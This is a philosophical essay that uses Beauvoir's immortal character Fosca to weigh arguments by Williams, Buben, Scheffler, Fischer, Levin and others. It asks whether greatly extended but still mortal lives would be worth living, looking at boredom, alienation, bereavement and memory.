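Beauvoir feared death, but she did not think that this terror gave life its meaning. In a line from *The Prime of Life* quoted in *Farewell Ceremonies*, an article on old age and bereavement, she recalls that from the time she knew she was mortal she "found the idea of death terrifying". Berk quotes her as saying something closer to the opposite of the view that terror gives life meaning: she learned it was possible to "accept death in order for life to keep its meaning". In the novel, Régine's terror of dying does not give her life meaning, while Armand, who accepts that he will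 die, keeps working for the revolution.

Williams's description does not fit her, then, although she does hold that death gives life meaning. So, in his own way, does he.

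## What the two cases show about greatly extended lives

Research on ageing now attracts billions of dollars, as Cave and Fischer point out in a book-length debate about whether anyone should choose to live for ever. Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, had the longest verified life so far. If the research succeeded, people might live for several centuries without growing old, and they would share some but not all of Fosca's condition.

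### Which of Fosca's troubles would remain

The clearest difference from Fosca is that people with greatly extended lives could still die. In *The Case Against Death* (2022), the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden argues that medicine should aim for contingent immortality, in which death remains possible. According to Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna's *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), Linden regards death as an evil because it deprives people of everything good they would have gone on to enjoy, including the skills and friendships they have spent decades building. He doubts that he would want to live for ever himself, and would choose to die once death seemed better than anything life still had to offer.

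A life like this would almost certainly end anyway. Suppose an ageless woman has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, however old she is. She can expect to live about 1,000 more years and has a 55 per cent chance of surviving the next 600, but her chance of surviving for ever is zero. Because she can die, she would escape several of Fosca's troubles. She could risk her life at the barricades or devote all of it to a marriage, and she would not have to fear being left alone with a mouse on a dead earth.

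She might not be the only one to live so long, either, provided nobody kept the treatment secret or reserved it for a few. Fosca would then have had equals, both in Carmona and in his marriage to Marianne. Williams replies that a whole world of Elinas would be just as bored as she is. If he is right, company won't cure the boredom, but it would still reduce loneliness and inequality.

Like Fosca, long-lived people would not age, and Moeller and colleagues think this would itself be a loss. They quote a letter in which a woman in her sixties tells her husband that she sees their history together in his scarred knees and her spider veins. But a couple could value such marks and still prefer healthy knees, and nothing in the novel suggests that Fosca stops caring because his body stays young.

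Memory is more worrying. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (Levin, 2024) quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas at length. Jonas thought that people who went on living indefinitely would either lose their past, and their identity with it, or live only in the past and have no real present. Fosca in the hotel garden looks like an example of the second. But most eighty-year-olds have forgotten much of their childhood without becoming someone else, and they have a present too. Nobody knows whether a healthy brain could keep that balance for six hundred years.

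People would also still lose loved ones, even if everyone had the treatment. If two ageless spouses each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying every year, they can expect about 500 years together, and the survivor can expect about 1,000 more without the other. Deaths would be much rarer than in Fosca's life, but people would have to live with each one for longer. Moeller and colleagues also expect some people to refuse the treatment or choose to die earlier than others. They ask whether anyone who had watched dozens of loved ones die would find it hard to love again. After several centuries of losses, Fosca can still love Marianne, but he cannot love Laure.

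### Buben's reasons for hope

Buben's *Existentialism and the Desirability of Immortality* (2022) looks to Beauvoir and other existentialists for reasons to think endless life could be worth living, although philosophers have often counted her among its critics. Di Ceglie (2023) explains in a review of the book that Buben accepts that the opposing arguments have some force, but thinks a never-ending existence offers more hope of personal meaning than a finite one. Buben responds to Williams by following Chappell in appealing to overlapping projects.

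The title of Buben's chapter on Beauvoir names grander ambitions, rekindled interests and limited memory as things that might encourage someone hoping for immortality. Fosca's story supports some of these more than others.

Fosca's ambitions do grow, from uniting Italy to uniting Europe in TIME's summary, but he responds to each failure by pursuing something larger, and his larger plans harm more people. A better example for Buben would be a long project that doesn't require anyone's obedience, such as a three-hundred-year experiment.

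The novel gives more support to the idea that interests can revive. Fosca keeps finding new ones for more than two centuries after he leaves the Habsburg court. Carlier, Marianne and the insurgents of 1830 each draw him back into activity after he has given something up, and TIME credits him with "fresh courage" in the Age of Reason. Even after his long sleep, he is interested enough in Régine to follow her to Paris.

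But the revivals don't last, and the later ones are weaker. Fosca joins the insurgents partly because of a family connection, and before long he finds that he wants nothing. He also tends to borrow his interests from mortals, and those he takes from Carlier and Marianne don't survive their deaths. This gives some hope to people who might live for centuries among others who do the same, because the people who inspired them would also live longer, but it gives much less to someone in Fosca's position.

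Limited memory might help by making old pursuits feel new, but Marianne dreads this kind of forgetting. If Fosca forgot her and loved someone else as if for the first time, her fear would come true. He does remember her, and his loyalty may be partly why he cannot love Laure.

Buben treats being unable to die as a danger in its own right. His chapter on Sartre discusses the dangers of necessary immortality and the importance of always having an exit. Fosca has no exit, so his despair doesn't refute the hope that Buben finds in the rest of Fosca's story.

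### How long is too long?

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that Williams's argument isn't specifically about living for ever. If a person can exhaust her categorical desires, she will do so after a finite time, and she will then be just as bored whether or not she lives for ever. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Williams could be right whether this happened after 342 years or 3,420,000. The difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a treatment that would let her live to 200, but she could not work out from Williams's argument which figure is closer to the truth.

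Scheffler thinks the underlying problem already exists in ordinary lives. People want to go on living as themselves, but they are most engaged when absorbed in something and not thinking about themselves. Once their interests are gone, they have only themselves left, and "we ourselves are, terminally, boring". The IEET essay questions whether the self has to be so constant. A person might always share some memories and desires with who she was a year earlier, even if she shared almost nothing with who she was fifty years earlier.

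Boredom may not be the only danger. Kathy Behrendt also sees a danger of alienation in Williams's remark that new experiences would leave an unchanging Elina detached. A bored person has used up the things she cared about, whereas an alienated person still cares about them but fewer and fewer other people do. Behrendt's examples are deliberately small: publishers stop printing books, chain stores take over small towns, and young people have never heard of the music an alienated person loves. She can still listen to it at home, but it mattered to her partly because other people loved it too. No single change like these would make anyone withdraw from the world, but their effects accumulate over several generations.

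Fosca is in this position when he looks at Marianne's portrait and realises that Armand has no interest in her. If many people lived for centuries, some of her friends might still be there to talk about her. But customs and tastes would keep changing, and old friends might change with them, so company would reduce the problem without removing it. Alienation also doesn't explain everything about Fosca, because he gave Carmona away himself rather than losing it because others stopped valuing it.

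Critics of Williams usually reply that people need not run out of reasons to live. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, argues that the possibility of running out is enough to show that death can come too late. This is true, but it applies to ordinary lives too, since some people outlive their reasons at seventy. A longer life leaves more time for this to happen, but it also means that fewer people suffer what Williams himself considers a misfortune, dying while they still have something to live for. To decide whether a longer life is worth having, one would need to know how likely and how bad each misfortune is.

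### Choosing to go on

Someone who can choose to die has some protection against living too long. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good*, Fischer discusses a thought experiment from Thomas Nagel, in which a healthy person chooses every Monday between another week of life and a painless death. Fischer would choose the extra week every time, and he says this is equivalent to choosing to live for ever. But a person who chooses week by week can change her mind the next Monday, and Fosca cannot, so the thought experiment is a good argument only for contingent immortality.

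The value of being able to end an immortal life depends on how well the person judges when to do it. If Fosca had been able to die when he shot himself, he would have missed his years with Marianne. A person might also stay alive for small comforts after her reasons for living had gone. Fischer doesn't think this would be so bad. He compares her to a bored passenger on a long flight who does the crossword and looks forward to a mediocre meal, and who still wouldn't want the plane to explode. He accepts that boredom could become so severe that nothing was even mildly amusing, and that such a life would not be worth choosing. Fosca seems to have reached that point in the hotel garden, where he barely eats.

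In *Why Immortality Could Be Good* (2024), Fischer renews his earlier criticism of Williams, arguing that Williams's framing of the issues has distorted the debate ever since. He also adopts a distinction from Setiya. Some activities, such as writing a particular book, aim at an end and can lose their appeal once a person reaches it. Others, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, have no built-in end, and some of these can stay compelling indefinitely. Most of what Fosca attempts belongs to the first kind. His marriage to Marianne is closer to the second, and it keeps his interest until she dies. Activities of the second kind can therefore help an immortal person avoid exhaustion, but not bereavement.

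Moeller and colleagues give a different reason for declining a much longer life. It concerns self-giving love, by which they mean serving another person's good and counting oneself fortunate to do so. Such love is often hard work, and they compare it to a race, which is easier to run if one knows roughly where it ends. They also think that being able to choose death could damage the relationships that make life worth continuing. They imagine a 225-year-old telling a partner of 190 years that death is now preferable to life together. A partner need not take a death from old age at ninety as a judgement on the marriage.

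This is a real drawback of contingent immortality, and Fosca's story doesn't show it, because he cannot leave anyone by choosing to die. The comparison with a race is less convincing, because mortals don't know how long they will live either, and parents can usually look after a child without knowing when they will die. Moeller and colleagues conclude only that love gives some people a defensible reason to stop living at about a hundred, and they concede that others might reasonably choose two or three hundred.

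Levin doubts that people can make the comparison. She criticises transhumanists, who want technology to free people from biological limits, for being sure that life without ageing would be better, and Jonas and the bioethicist Leon Kass for being sure that it would be worse. She relies on Immanuel Kant's view that people can know only what they could possibly experience. She argues that people can understand themselves only as existing for a finite time, so they cannot grasp what an endless existence would be like and have no rational basis for ranking it above or below their own. She also uses L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which changes people in ways they cannot understand beforehand, to argue that an individual could not prudently choose agelessness.

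The argument from Kant works better against claims about eternity than against claims about medicine. Levin knows that ageless people could still die in accidents, but she uses "ageless" and "immortal" interchangeably. An ageless woman of 300 would have lived for a finite time, and so would Fosca at any age. Levin also accepts that people can understand the idea of a longer life. Her point about transformation is harder to answer, though a person who could reconsider every decade would be taking a smaller leap than Fosca did. She warns that people cannot imagine life without ageing and keep everything else the same, because their commitments are bound up with their fragility. The same caution applies to anyone who removes one feature of Fosca's condition and assumes the rest of him would not change.

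Papademas (2026), in *Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy*, is more confident that something essential would be lost. He argues that scarce time makes choices urgent, that a life needs an end to have the shape of a story, and that values such as sacrifice and legacy depend on one generation making way for the next. He borrows Scheffler's comparison to a party, where guests make the most of the evening because they know it will finish. If the party went on for ever, they could always come tomorrow. Papademas thinks the damage would begin once people saw death as a technical problem instead of a limit on every human life, even if they could still die. But he allows that not every extension of life would have this effect.

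People with centuries to live would still face deadlines unrelated to their own deaths. Armand wants to get children out of the factories soon because they are there now. If the law came too late for one of them, she could not get her childhood back even if she lived to 300. Papademas also predicts that people who expected to live for ever but could still die in an accident would avoid almost any danger, because they would be risking an infinite future. But with a constant 1 in 1,000 risk of dying each year, their expected future would be about 1,000 years, not infinite. With even that much to lose, Carlier might have thought longer before setting out for China.

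Papademas considers the reply that an immortal could divide her life into chapters, each with its own aims, but answers that this merely recreates the limits death already provides. Perhaps it does, but if chapters can give her life enough structure to be meaningful, she doesn't need death to provide that structure.

### Fiction as evidence

Nobody has lived for several centuries, so philosophers have turned to fictional lives, which support different conclusions. Buben (2021), in *The Hope of Meaningful Immortality*, compares Elina with the title character of Leonid Andreyev's story *Lazarus*. For Buben, Lazarus represents the idea that the brief significance of a life vanishes beside the infinite nothingness of death. Andreyev's story thus suggests that the certainty of death spoils life's meaning, whereas Beauvoir's novel suggests that immortality would.

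Literariness concludes from Fosca's condition that mortality and helplessness define what it is to be human or give life its meaning. One character cannot establish this. Beauvoir gave the elixir to a ruler who wanted to control everything around him, and Armand or Laure might have lived through six centuries quite differently.

A single believable case can still undermine an assumption. Fosca's centuries in power count against his own belief that rulers fail only because they die too soon. His grief for Marianne makes it easier to doubt that an immortal's apathy must come from having done everything. Readers can judge whether that grief is plausible by thinking of widowers they have known. They have no similar experience for judging the scene in which, after five and a half centuries, he lies down in the forest and no longer wants anything.
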